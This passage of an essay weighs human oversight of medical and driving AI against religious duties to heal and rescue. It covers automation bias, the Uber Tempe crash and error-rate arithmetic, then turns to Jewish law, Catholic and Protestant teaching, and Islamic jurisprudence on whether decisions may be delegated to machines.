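AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, distinguishes several ways attention fails. Automation bias is strongest when people are busy or short of time, which is when hospitals are most likely to want AI. Automation complacency means monitoring a system poorly because it is usually reliable, and vigilance falls further as months pass without an error. If a doctor reviews 50 outputs a day from a program that is wrong once in a thousand times, she'll see about one error every four working weeks.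 The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Catholic doctors' federation want physicians to question AI every time, which becomes harder as the AI improves.

Driving offers the clearest example of a person failing in this role. In March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking at her phone. The car's warning came about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to brake or steer effectively.

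Even careful people struggle with this kind of late handover. A driver who has not been steering needs time to notice the danger, work out what the car is doing and act, but the software tends to hand over control when there is least time left. The board blamed the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little to guard against complacency.

The car would have hit Herzberg even without the driver, and an attentive driver could probably have saved her, so the crash does not show that the car would have been safer with no driver. An inattentive reviewer does harm indirectly. A company may put a worse machine on the road, or a hospital may buy one, because it counts on a person to catch the errors. In the formula, the check then raises e without raising w.

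Doctors who watch a machine closely also have reasons to give in to it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a *BMJ* article, describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. She might therefore order the biopsy against her own judgment. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that having doctors check AI tools shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and rests on the "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can reliably find the errors of complex systems.

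*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a similar argument that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made in the *Lancet* in June. They argue that human oversight of medical AI is often symbolic, because clinicians lack the time and freedom to question what they are shown. They add that a single reviewer is unlikely to notice when a system harms particular groups of patients, since the pattern appears only across many cases. They think requiring a doctor to be always available may even increase the risk in poorer countries where one doctor has a huge number of patients.

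Critics of human judgment can use much of this, but neither article recommends letting machines act alone. Both criticize oversight that is only nominal. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to make it effective, partly by moving liability from individual doctors to the institutions that build and use the systems. In a survey by the physicians' network Sermo, 99% of doctors said they should keep the final word, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. That figure doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors have the final word.

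Symbolic oversight is a problem for the non-delegation teaching as well. If a doctor approves every treatment without reviewing it, the machine has in practice made the decision, and her signature doesn't make the decision hers in the sense the Vatican texts require. Defenders of the teaching therefore have their own reason to ask for checks that work.

### What a useful check needs

A reviewer is most likely to improve on the machine when she has relevant information it lacks. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had reported, and the better bail judges noticed facts the score didn't include. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives an invented case. A 75-year-old man with a small blood clot in the lung has had internal bleeding before. A well-tested program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but his doctor would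 rather wait and monitor him. She can see that he is stable, and he tells her he has had bad experiences with these drugs and is afraid of bleeding again.

Medical guidelines do not settle which of them is right, so a formula that sorts answers into right and wrong doesn't fit the case well. The patient's fear is a reason to reconsider the treatment even if the program has estimated his risks perfectly. But extra information helps only a reviewer who can use it. The weaker bail judges also had private information, and it made their decisions worse.

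One way to limit bad overrides, which Pozzi and colleagues attribute to Kempt and Nagel, is to ask another doctor when the first disagrees with the machine. Suppose an override takes effect only if a second reviewer independently agrees, and each reviewer would override 40% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. Together they override 16% of wrong answers and 0.64% of right ones, so the ratio between the two rates rises from 5 to 25. If the machine errs 10% of the time, one reviewer raises the error rate to 13.2%, while two lower it to 9.0%. If the machine errs 2% of the time, two reviewers still raise the rate slightly, to 2.3%. Real doctors with the same training who see the same scan won't be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. Pozzi and colleagues don't think a second opinion is always the answer, since doctors and the machine may each be partly right.

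Reviewers also need enough time. In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. This doesn't prove that the extra time caused the benefit, but it fits the poor record of judges who gave each defendant less than five minutes. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a summary of a comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, adds that reviewers must understand the system, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. The Tempe driver had no practical ability to intervene once the warning came, although she had full authority to brake.

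Finally, the reviewer's errors have to differ from the machine's. Suppose a doctor who would misjudge 150 of 1,000 scans on her own checks a program that misjudges 100. If her errors are unrelated to the program's, she will share about 15 of its 100 mistakes and could recognise the other 85. If the same blurred or unusual scans mislead them both, she might share 80 and could recognise only 20. To avoid adding more errors than she removes, she would then have to override fewer than about 2% of the program's right answers, compared with about 9% in the first case. Her own error rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital can't tell whether its doctors are useful as a check by testing only their accuracy.

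This difference may shrink as doctors and AI work together. AHRQ warns of deskilling, in which a radiologist who relies on AI gradually loses the ability to read scans without it. A doctor who learned from AI's answers is also more likely to make its mistakes. A hospital that wants doctors to keep catching AI's errors may therefore have to make them read some scans without it, even if they make more mistakes on those scans.

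## Jewish law on healing, rescue and the more expert physician

The outcome objection's fourth premise is that people who run a system, or make its rules, have a duty to prevent deaths when they can. Jewish law (halakhah) contains unusually detailed rules about this duty. Rabbis have debated for centuries when one person must rescue another, which doctor a patient should trust and what a doctor owes after a mistake. Critics and defenders of human judgment can both find support in the rabbis' answers.

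### Saving life and its three exceptions

Pikuach nefesh is the principle that saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment. The main discussion is in the Talmud, the collection of ancient rabbinic debate, in the tractate Yoma (84b–85b). In one case there, a building collapses on the Sabbath, and people must clear the rubble even if they don't know whether anyone is underneath or still alive. Sabbath law would otherwise forbid this work. The rabbis propose several sources for the rule. Samuel cites Leviticus 18:5, which tells people to live by the commandments, and reasons that they should therefore not die by them. Rava, a later rabbi, thinks this is the best proof because it also covers uncertain danger.

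Saving a life does not justify idolatry, murder or certain forbidden sexual relations, such as incest. Rabbi Daniel Nevins retells the story behind the exception for murder in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a legal opinion for the Conservative movement, a branch of Judaism that accepts halakhah as binding but is more willing than Orthodox Judaism to revise it. In the story, a man says that the lord of his town has ordered him to kill someone or die himself. Rava tells him to accept death and asks, "Why do you think that your blood is redder than his?"

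Pikuach nefesh is therefore different from a rule to minimize deaths. Nevins cites an early rabbinic text about a group under siege whose attackers demand one person and threaten to kill everyone if the group refuses. The group may not choose someone to hand over, even though more people will die if they refuse. They may hand a person over only if the attackers have named him, although one rabbi in the text is more lenient. So a critic who relies on pikuach nefesh must show that his way of saving lives doesn't involve murder. This is easy for mammograms, because nobody kills a patient by taking away a radiologist's power to override a program.

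### The duty to hire a rescuer

In *Babylonian Talmud, Sanhedrin 73a*, the rabbis derive the duty to save someone who is drowning, or under attack by robbers or wild animals, from Leviticus 19:16, "You shall not stand idly by the blood of your neighbor" (as translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts). They ask why this verse is necessary, since another verse, about returning lost property, already implies that we must restore a person's life to him. They answer that the property verse alone might require only a rescue with one's own hands, and that Leviticus adds the duty to take trouble and hire others.

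Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and physician, repeats the duty to hire rescuers in his code of law. In Sefaria's *Rambam, Laws of the Murderer and Protecting Life 1:14*, he also condemns anyone who hears of a plot against another person and fails to warn them.

A critic could argue from both points. If a man who can't swim must pay someone who can, then a hospital whose doctors miss tumours should arguably pay for a program that finds them. The Talmud speaks of hiring people, but a machine could also save a drowning man. A hospital that ignores a program's warning is also a little like the man who hears of the plot and keeps quiet. The comparison is weaker if the warnings are often wrong, and in the ScreenTrustCAD trial many of them were probably false alarms.

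### Yoreh De'ah 336:1 read closely

The most important passage for the objection is in the Shulchan Aruch, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code, still a standard reference. In Yoreh De'ah 336:1 (available with notes on Sefaria), Karo writes that the Torah permits physicians to heal, and that healing is a religious duty and a form of pikuach nefesh, saving a life. A physician who withholds treatment "is regarded as one who sheds blood", even if somebody else could treat the patient, because a person does not merit healing from everyone. But he also forbids a physician to practise unless he is an expert and nobody greater is present, and says that a physician who breaks this rule sheds blood too.

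These rules, read literally, would allow only the best doctor in any hospital to work. Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg, a twentieth-century authority on medical halakhah, avoided this result by applying the ban only when the greater expert is readily available and by exempting well-understood conditions that the lesser doctor can manage. A competent doctor must therefore treat ordinary illnesses even if a better one is available, but should defer to the better doctor when the case is beyond her.

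This helps the critic with difficult cases, because a program already running on the hospital's computers is as available as any expert could be. It helps him less with routine cases, such as renewing a prescription, which Waldenberg's exemption would usually let an ordinary doctor keep handling.

The defender can rely on Karo's reason for requiring a doctor to treat a patient even when another doctor is available, which is that not every doctor may be able to heal that patient. Rabbis have explained this differently. Waldenberg thought the patient's confidence in the doctor might matter, while others cite a Talmudic teaching that Heaven decides in advance who will cure each illness. If confidence matters, researchers can test whether patients recover better with a doctor they trust, and some patients may come to trust software more. If Heaven chooses the healer, we can't tell from a lower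 average error rate who will cure a particular patient. But neither explanation rules out a cure through a machine, and both give a better reason to offer the patient a doctor and a program than to withhold either.

### How much better the expert must be

Patients have more freedom than doctors here. Maimonides tells people to treat the dangerously ill according to the instructions of a local physician. Rabbi Kapach infers from this that they need not seek a greater expert farther away, according to a note in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath 2*. Rabbi Yitzchak Zilberstein, an Israeli authority on medical law, finds support in the story of Moses' mother, who put him in a wicker basket although a stronger one would have protected him better. The wicker was safe enough, so she did not have to pay for more protection. An older source, the *Birkei Yosef*, requires patients to seek the most expert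 physician, but Waldenberg thinks this applied when healers had no licences.

A dangerously ill patient may still choose the greater expert, and may even break the Sabbath to reach him. Rabbi Asher Weiss, a contemporary authority, holds that even when the better care is optional, in some cases the patient's own decision to seek it creates an obligation. Someone content with a competent doctor need not go further, but once he asks for an expert who offers a significantly better chance, others must help him get there. By the same reasoning, a patient could keep her doctor even if a program were somewhat more accurate, but a rule that denied the program to a patient who wanted it would be harder to defend.

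Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, another leading twentieth-century authority, considered how much better care must be to count as saving a life. Parents wanted to move their child from a competent heart surgeon to a renowned one. He ruled that a gift towards the cost would count as charity if the expected outcome with the renowned surgeon was significantly better, because the move would then be a matter of pikuach nefesh (saving a life). Elsewhere he described a possible danger to life as one that most people would fear and avoid.

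By that standard, patients and officials may see the same program differently. In the invented region described earlier, removing the doctors lowered the risk of death per scan by only 1 in 20,000. Few patients would change hospitals for that. But an official responsible for 200,000 scans a year could expect the change to prevent ten deaths, which anyone would want to do. Auerbach was ruling on one child's operation, so his standard doesn't settle which comparison an official should use.

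### What a physician owes after an error

Under Karo's rules, a physician's liability depends on permission as well as skill. A physician who practises without a court's permission must pay for any injury, even if he is an expert. If he has permission and injures a patient by mistake, no human court may make him pay, though he remains answerable to Heaven. A physician who learns that he has killed a patient by mistake must go into exile, the biblical penalty for accidental killing. The *Arukh HaShulchan*, a later work, treats a medical diploma as the modern form of a court's permission. It holds a physician with permission answerable to Heaven only for negligence, and considers a careful physician who errs free of sin.

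Jacob ben Asher, whose fourteenth-century code was the model for Karo's, worried about doctors who do too little. Fink (2020), in *Arba`ah Turim*, translates his warning that nobody should disregard pain for fear of killing someone by mistake. A defender can cite these rules on behalf of a conscientious doctor who wrongly overrides a program. A critic can reply that fear of an occasional fatal error does not justify leaving the program unused. Catholic theologians and civil courts also have to decide whether a doctor who ignores a reliable program is negligent.

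### Can a machine be the greater expert?

The laws of Yom Kippur, a day of fasting, are a useful comparison because they cover cases where doctors disagree about a danger to life. The table gives the rulings of Karo and later commentators on whether a sick person should fast.

| Doctors' opinions | Ruling |
|---|---|
| One says he must eat, one says he may fast | He eats, even if the doctor who would let him fast is more expert |
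| One says he must eat, two say he may fast | He fasts, unless the doctor who wants him to eat is a preeminent expert |
| Two say he must eat, a hundred say he may fast | He eats |

If the program counted as a doctor, the second row would describe the Swedish woman's mammogram, because the program disagreed with two radiologists. The radiologists would prevail unless the program was a preeminent expert. If only one radiologist had disagreed with it, the program's warning would prevail even if the radiologist was more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because an unnecessary biopsy can harm a patient, whereas eating on Yom Kippur rarely harms a sick person. Still, the rabbis have long accepted that when two opinions conflict, following the less expert one may be safest.

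Rabbi Yosef Zvi Rimon, rabbinic head of the Jerusalem College of Technology, discusses medical AI in *The Next Frontier in Jewish Law*, a 2020 interview in the Orthodox Union's magazine, Jewish Action. He accepts that computers reach more precise conclusions than doctors because they have much more data, but adds that they are fallible and lack human intuition. He doesn't say whether a doctor must defer to a computer.

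His examples from ritual law suggest an answer. Rimon would let a robot check clothes for a forbidden mixture of wool and linen, because the check is a technical process and the Torah doesn't require a human to do it. But a Torah scroll written by a robot would be invalid, however perfect its lettering, because the writer must be a Jewish person with *da'at*, or understanding. Diagnosis seems closer to checking clothes, because a tumour that a program finds is real whether or not the program understands it.

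However, besides judging illness accurately, Karo's physician has a duty to heal, practises with permission, and answers to a court or to Heaven if he fails. No present machine meets that description. It may be better to see the program as an instrument and the doctor who uses it well as the greater expert. That reading supports the weak form of the outcome objection. It could support the strong form only if the best doctor were one who knew that her overrides did more harm than good and therefore let the program decide.

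### When families decide for a patient

In Jewish Action's *AI in Medicine* (spring 2026), Rabbi Jason Weiner, senior rabbi of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, writes that if AI improves care, one might argue that "its responsible use may itself be halachically required". He bases this on the duties to save lives, to give patients the best possible care and not to stand idly by with information that could save someone. He presents this weak form of the objection as an argument, not a ruling.

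Weiner also recommends human oversight, partly because a program may have hidden priorities. In one case he cites, GPT-4 gave opposite recommendations about the same patient depending on whether users told it to act as a doctor or as an insurance reviewer. He also worries about self-fulfilling forecasts. If a program predicts that a patient will die and his doctors then limit treatment, he may die when he could have lived. The prediction would then look correct, so a hospital could not find the problem by checking the program's forecasts against outcomes.

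Weiner's remedies include clinical trials, regular audits and specialists trained in both religion and AI. He compares the specialists to the supervisors many Orthodox rabbis required for fertility treatment. He also calls it "generally wise" to keep people in the loop. Most of this practical advice addresses present dangers, which better systems might reduce.

His argument is different when a patient can't speak for himself and nobody knows what he would want. Auerbach thought doctors ask the family because relatives can best tell what the patient would have preferred. Weiner infers that a program that could predict those wishes more accurately might override the family. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the same period, implied that doctors ask relatives because they have the patient's best interests at heart, so we can assume he would want what they suggest. On this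 view, Weiner argues, the family should take precedence however accurate the program is, because their love and commitment matter most.

Weiner mentions an unpublished University of Florida study in which relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly about 40% of the time and an AI system about 75%. If the patients had only two options, 40% would be worse than tossing a coin, so the result is hard to interpret without more details. If the result held up, it would matter much more on Auerbach's view than on Feinstein's. After weighing these views and speaking with Weiss, Weiner concludes that the program may inform the decision but the people closest to the patient should make it.

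Feinstein's view gives defenders of human judgment a reason that holds however accurate machines become, but it applies to few of the decisions in dispute. A radiologist who has never met the patient, for example, doesn't love her as a relative would. The view also depends on what the patient would want. If a patient had said he trusted the program more than his brothers, Feinstein's reasoning would seem to favour the program.

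### The Conservative ruling and its exception for delay

Nevins' legal opinion, or responsum, makes a broader claim for human judgment. The Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved it by 18 votes to none on 19 June 2019. Orthodox Jews don't treat the committee's rulings as binding, but Nevins uses many of the same sources as Orthodox rabbis.

Nevins begins with the law of agency. The rabbis generally treat an agent's act as the act of the person who sent him, but someone who commits a crime on another's orders is himself liable. This exception assumes that the agent has duties of his own and could have refused. The Talmud contrasts such an agent with a courtyard. If an owner acquires stolen goods through his courtyard, he is liable, because the courtyard can't refuse them. Nevins treats today's machines like the courtyard and concludes that liability stays with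 a person, although he leaves open how designers, sellers and users should share it. Rimon likewise compares a driverless car that kills someone to an owner's goring bull.

These rules determine who is responsible for harm, but they don't require a person to approve each decision. A bull's owner, for example, is responsible for the harm it does even when he is nowhere near it.

Nevins gives separate reasons for reserving decisions to people. He argues that a moral agent needs a body, a sense of mortality and the capacity for guilt, none of which a machine has. He takes the critics' case seriously, attributing 90% of American road deaths to driver error. Discussing weapons, he writes that better autonomous systems might one day be "not only permissible but arguably mandatory", and a note extends this remark to civilian uses. Yet he rules that only humans have the right and responsibility to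 make life-and-death decisions, and that they must supervise AI and authorise lethal actions in transport, medicine and war.

Nevins allows an exception when the delay needed to consult a person would endanger life. This fits an old principle of Sabbath law. According to the Alter Rebbe's *Shulchan Aruch*, a code by the Hasidic leader Shneur Zalman of Liadi, anyone who stops to ask whether he may break the Sabbath for a person in mortal danger is like someone who sheds blood. Nevins also needs the exception for driverless cars, because no person could approve each swerve in time. He proposes emergency rules for the cars, such as risking damage to property to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

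Nevins's exception lets people skip the human check when waiting for it would kill a patient. A critic can ask why they must keep the check when the reviewer's mistakes would kill just as many. Nevins could reply that no human decision is possible in an emergency, whereas a reviewer who errs has at least made a decision and can answer for it. That difference is real, but it doesn't affect the patient's chance of survival, and protecting that chance was presumably why Nevins allowed the exception.

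The ruling also leaves unclear what counts as a lethal action. Firing a missile at someone plainly counts, but missing cancer on a mammogram is an error made while trying to save a life. Some of Nevins' descriptions of the technology are out of date. He wrote that virtual health assistants had no power to diagnose or choose treatment, and he later acknowledged in New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI* that large language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years. But his main reasons concern guilt and responsibility, so more accurate models don't refute them.

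### What kind of rule non-delegation would have to be

If the non-delegation teaching were an ordinary prohibition in Jewish law, pikuach nefesh, the duty to save life, would override it. Jewish law requires people to clear rubble on the Sabbath to reach someone who may already be dead, so it would be hard to justify refusing a life-saving program because a rule reserved the decision to a doctor. A Jewish defender of the teaching therefore has to show either that it is a different kind of rule or that the evidence that the program saves lives is too weak.

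Nevins might connect it to the exception for murder. This is plausible for weapons, since his main concern there is that a machine would choose which people to kill. It is much less plausible for diagnosis, where the aim is to keep the patient alive whether a doctor or a program makes the decision.

He might instead say that healing, like writing a Torah scroll, counts only if a person does it. But the duty to hire rescuers is evidence against this, because its purpose is the victim's survival. Karo also places healing under pikuach nefesh (saving a life), not among the rituals.

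The defender's stronger reply is that nobody has shown the program saves lives. He can't demand certainty, because pikuach nefesh applies even when the danger is doubtful. But Jewish law treats doubt about whether a remedy works differently. In the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, most of the rabbis forbid a man bitten by a mad dog to eat part of its liver, a popular cure that breaks the dietary laws. Maimonides explains that people may break a commandment only for a remedy that reason or experience supports.

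By that standard, AI support for radiologists has a reasonable claim, since it helped them detect more cancers in the MASAI trial. There is less evidence for letting a program clear scans alone. If removing the doctor might also cost lives, pikuach nefesh applies on both sides, and people have to judge which arrangement is safer. The defender can then argue for keeping the doctor, but only until there is better evidence.

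Another reply distinguishes patients who are already present from people who might be in danger later. In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Ezekiel Landau of Prague considered an autopsy that might teach surgeons how to save later patients. He held that pikuach nefesh could justify it only if a patient who might benefit was already present. Otherwise, he reasoned, people could prepare medicines every Sabbath in case somebody fell ill. A hospital with scans waiting has such patients, but an official writing rules for next year's traffic may not. The Torah protects future strangers in other ways, for example by requiring a railing around a flat roof (Deuteronomy 22:8), so the official would still have a duty to make the roads safer. But a critic could not simply assume that this duty overrides other commandments.

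The defender could also make a weaker demand. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins briefly summarizes his responsum and writes that a human "must remain responsible, especially for matters of life and death". If that means only that somebody must answer for what the program does, a hospital can comply without giving a doctor the power to override each result. The rule would then not prevent any rescue, so pikuach nefesh would not override it.

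## Christian and Islamic duties to heal and rescue

Christianity has no exact equivalent of pikuach nefesh, the Jewish principle of saving life, so a critic has to infer from stories, catechisms and moral theology how strong the Christian duty to rescue is and what it can override. Islamic law is closer to Jewish law in form because jurists have ruled in detail on when a sick person must accept treatment and when a healer must pay for a mistake.

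### The Samaritan, the innkeeper and the physician

In Luke's Gospel (10:25–37), Jesus tells a story about a man whom robbers leave half dead on the road from Jerusalem to Jericho. A priest and a Levite, who served in the temple, pass by on the other side. A Samaritan, from a people many Jews despised, bandages the man, takes him to an inn and looks after him. The next day he pays the innkeeper to continue the care. Jesus tells his listener to go and do likewise.

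Some readers think the priest kept away because biblical law forbade priests to touch most corpses and the man looked dead. Luke gives no reason, but if they are right, the story is close to the critic's complaint, because the priest kept a religious rule and left a man to die. Jesus makes a similar point more directly in Mark's Gospel (3:1–5), where he asks whether the law allows saving life or killing on the Sabbath, and then heals a man's hand. A defender of human judgment can answer that Jesus didn't treat every commandment this way and would hardly have approved of murder to save a life. So the critic has to show that the non-delegation teaching is more like the Sabbath rule than the ban on murder.

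The Samaritan also handed over part of the care. The innkeeper presumably decided when to feed the man and change his bandages without asking permission. But the innkeeper was a person who could answer for what he did, and the Samaritan promised to come back and pay any further costs. The story therefore gives some support to delegating care while staying responsible for it, but only when the delegate is another human being.

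Sirach, a Jewish book of wisdom that Catholics and Orthodox Christians include in the Bible and most Protestants do not, tells the sick to honour physicians because God created them (38:1–15). It says that God also created medicines from the earth and that a sensible person will not despise them. The patient should pray and then keep the physician close, since physicians also pray for success in diagnosis and healing. A critic of religious limits on AI can compare an accurate program to the medicines, and a defender of those limits can reply that the patient keeps his physician. The passage does not consider a medicine that works better without the physician's involvement.

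### What the catechisms require

Paragraph 2269 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church prohibits refusing to help a person in danger, or exposing someone to mortal danger without a grave reason. People are not guilty of a death they did not intend, unless they caused it by acting without a proportionate reason.

Both sides can use this reference to reasons. In the invented region described earlier, ten patients a year died because of the human check, and a critic can say that the hospitals exposed them to mortal danger. A defender can reply that having a person answer for each decision is a grave reason, but must then explain why it is grave enough to justify ten deaths and why no less harmful measure would serve the same purpose.

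Under paragraph 2290 of the Catechism, people incur grave guilt if they endanger others on the road through drunkenness or a love of speed. Such people drive worse than they could, but a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit also imposes some risk. The American figures that Teoh and colleagues used for human drivers imply that someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 3,800 chance each year of being in a fatal crash. Catholics have not generally considered such ordinary driving a sin. If driverless cars became cheap and common, people's idea of a reasonable risk might change. Someone who knows that he drives badly at night, and could take a safer driverless taxi for the same price, already has a rather weak excuse for driving himself.

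Many Presbyterian churches still use the Westminster Larger Catechism, which English and Scottish churchmen wrote in the 1640s. The catechism interprets the commandment against killing as requiring "careful studies, and lawful endeavors" to preserve life (question 135), and it lists "neglecting or withdrawing the lawful and necessary means of preservation of life" among the sins the commandment forbids (question 136).

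A program is hardly a necessary means where two good radiologists already read every scan, but it may be one in a hospital with no radiologist. Even a necessary means is lawful only if using it breaks no other commandment, so showing that a program is necessary doesn't settle whether handing a decision to a machine is wrong. "Studies" meant earnest efforts in seventeenth-century English, and it seems fair to count finding out which system misses fewer tumours as one of them.

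### Is an accurate algorithm an ordinary means?

Catholic moral theology limits the duty to preserve life. People must use "ordinary" means, which offer a reasonable hope of benefit without excessive burden, but may refuse "extraordinary" means, which offer too little hope or impose too great a burden. A treatment that hospitals use every day, such as a ventilator, may be extraordinary for a dying patient who would gain only a few painful hours from it. Many theologians now prefer the terms "proportionate" and "disproportionate" because the older terms can be misread as describing how common a treatment is.

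Theologians developed the distinction in the sixteenth century, when surgeons amputated limbs without anaesthetic. The theologians counted pain, expense and even intense horror of a procedure as burdens. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish Dominican, thought a sick man could eat eggs and other common food even if his doctor recommended chicken and partridge and those would help him live longer. Like the rabbis who discussed the basket in which Moses' mother hid him, Vitoria didn't require people to seek the best protection available.

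An accurate program that helps a doctor looks like an ordinary means for most patients, since it causes no pain and costs little per scan. If the invented region pays $5 a scan for 200,000 scans a year, the program costs $1 million a year and saves 20 lives, or $50,000 per life, which a rich country would consider cheap. At $500 a scan, each life saved would cost $5 million, and a poor country could probably save many more people by buying vaccines. Pope Pius XII told doctors in 1957 that what counts as ordinary depends on persons, places, times and culture, so the same program could be an ordinary means in Stockholm and an extraordinary one in a poor rural district.

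The distinction helps the critic less when he wants to remove the doctor, because it applies to means that a patient receives, and a doctor's absence is not one of them. The critic could say that the relevant means is a reading by the program alone, which was slightly safer in the invented region. The burden would then include whatever the patient loses when no person considers her case. That loss is probably very small for a woman who would never have met the radiologist, but it could be large for a man deciding whether to stop chemotherapy.

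A patient who can't bear to have a program decide may refuse it, just as the older theologians let patients refuse an operation that horrified them. But his horror is no reason for the hospital to withhold the program from other patients.

### Why prohibitions bind more strictly than duties to act

Even a clear duty to use an accurate program wouldn't by itself defeat the Vatican's rule against delegating treatment decisions. Pope John Paul II explained why in paragraph 52 of his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*. Prohibitions such as the one against murder bind everyone in every circumstance. A duty to do good depends on the situation, because nobody can foresee everything it will require and because other people or events can prevent us from acting. For example, a doctor can always refrain from killing her patients, even when they are in distant towns and she can't treat them all at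 once.

John Paul II did not think prohibitions were more important than duties to do good, even though only prohibitions bind in every circumstance. The command to love one's neighbour, he wrote, has a lower limit but no upper one, so someone who breaks no prohibition may still have done far too little. The Westminster Larger Catechism also distinguishes prohibitions from duties in its answer to question 99. What God forbids "is at no time to be done", but people need not perform every particular duty at all times.

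Although paragraph 2269 words it as a prohibition, the rule against refusing assistance forbids a failure to act. Whether someone has refused assistance depends on what he could do and what else he had to do. The duty to assist is therefore of the more flexible kind, and an absolute prohibition would override it.

For a Catholic, the number of deaths matters only if delegating the decision to AI isn't wrong in itself. If it is wrong in itself, as murder is, no number of lives saved would justify it, and the outcome objection fails at its fifth premise. If it isn't, the duty to rescue can outweigh the reasons for keeping the decision with a person.

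The case for an absolute prohibition on delegating decisions to AI is weak where the aim is to heal. In paragraph 80 of *Veritatis Splendor*, John Paul II gives examples of acts that are wrong in themselves, including murder, torture and slavery. A doctor who lets a program choose an insulin dose does nothing like these. She wants the patient to recover and has good reason to think the program will help.

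Catholic hospitals also implant defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock without a person approving each one. A defender of religious limits on delegation may reply that a cardiologist made the decision in advance by choosing the settings. That is reasonable, but someone who accepts it can no longer object to every machine that acts on a patient without approval. They have to ask how a person set up the machine and who is responsible for it.

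Perhaps the best argument for an absolute rule is that patients have a right to have a person make the decision, and that leaving it to a machine treats them as objects. Slavery is wrong for this reason, even if the slave is well fed. But it is hard to believe that a program does a woman any comparable wrong when it correctly clears her mammogram, particularly if she agreed to it beforehand. The argument is much stronger for weapons, as it is in Jewish law. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

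### How Christian health bodies apply the teaching

In 2026, Catholic health organisations repeated the teaching while giving considerable weight to the duty to heal. Catholic Health Australia's members run more than 90 hospitals and provide about 30% of the country's private hospital care. Its *Safe and responsible use of Artificial Intelligence across the care economy* (2026) lists among its principles that decisions about treatment must always remain with the human person. It also states that where hospitals can reasonably meet the conditions for responsible use, failing to engage with AI is also a risk, and they should not default to inaction.

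This is close to the weak form of the outcome objection, but some of the conditions could delay good programs. Hospitals must formally assess a tool's effect on the most marginalised patients who use the service before deploying it. That seems worth some delay, since Catholic Health Australia notes that the images most often used to train skin-cancer programs show too few people with darker skin, and that the programs perform worse for them.

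The organisation also wants hospitals to reconsider any clinical system they can't adequately explain. This request is harder to defend if the aim is to prevent deaths, because the most accurate system may also be the hardest to explain.

Some of the benefits don't require giving up a human check. When Cabrini Health, one of the organisation's members, piloted software that writes up consultations, doctors still made every treatment decision, and emergency patients completed their care 24 minutes earlier on average.

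In the United States, *Putting Ethics Into Practice* (Daly, 2026) lists seven norms for AI in Catholic health care, following a conference at Boston College that spring. One is that human decision-makers must stay responsible for all health-care actions, and that professionals should not delegate "moral responsibility" to algorithms. This demand is narrower than the Vatican's, since a hospital could let a program clear the least suspicious mammograms and still take full responsibility for any cancers the program missed. Another norm is that AI should expand access to care, especially for people who lack it.

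Daly takes his model of healing from Mark's Gospel (1:40–45), where Jesus is moved with pity for a man with leprosy, touches him, cures him and so restores him to his community. Luke uses the same Greek verb for the Samaritan's pity. On this view, mercy means both suffering with someone and relieving their suffering. A program can help only with the relief, so Daly has good reason to resist the idea that doctors are only technicians of the body. But a compassionate doctor who misses a tumour that the program would have found has also shown only part of this mercy.

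Daly would make the norms effective by building them into managers' annual reviews. For example, a hospital's board could judge its chief executive on patients' experience of AI or on clinicians' job satisfaction. A critic would want the board to count missed diagnoses as well, and Daly's first norm, that AI must promote patients' well-being, supports this.

Protestants have no central authority that could issue a rule like the Vatican's. *First Principles for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cheshire, 2021) gives one doctor's view. Cheshire is a neurologist at the Mayo Clinic in Florida, and his essay also appeared in the magazine of the Christian Medical Fellowship, an evangelical association of British doctors. He criticises people who expect technology to save society, and people who reject medical AI out of nostalgia, because they would deny patients its benefits. He also criticises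 a pragmatism that considers only measurable risks and benefits, since it could justify any evil that promised a greater good.

Cheshire insists that doctors keep the power to override a program's decision when they "believe [it] to be morally wrong and harmful to patients". His examples suggest they would need this power when a decision depends on values as well as facts. A doctor might accept a program's diagnosis of cancer because the program has a proven record with similar images, but would be right to question a program that advised an elderly patient to forgo life-prolonging treatment and gave no reasons. A good record is strong evidence that a diagnosis is correct, but no error rate can show that advice about prolonging a life reflects the right values.

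This would give critics most of what they want for mammograms while keeping human judgment for decisions about the end of life. But it would be difficult to apply in a hospital, because a doctor who disagrees with a program about a dose can easily persuade herself that its answer is harmful and therefore morally wrong. Cheshire does not suggest how to prevent this.

### When Islamic law requires treatment

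Muslim scholars often approach new technology through the aims of Islamic law. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) list the five aims that classical scholars identified: preserving religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. (*Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence.) AbuTaleb and colleagues would judge a diagnostic program by how well it helps preserve life.

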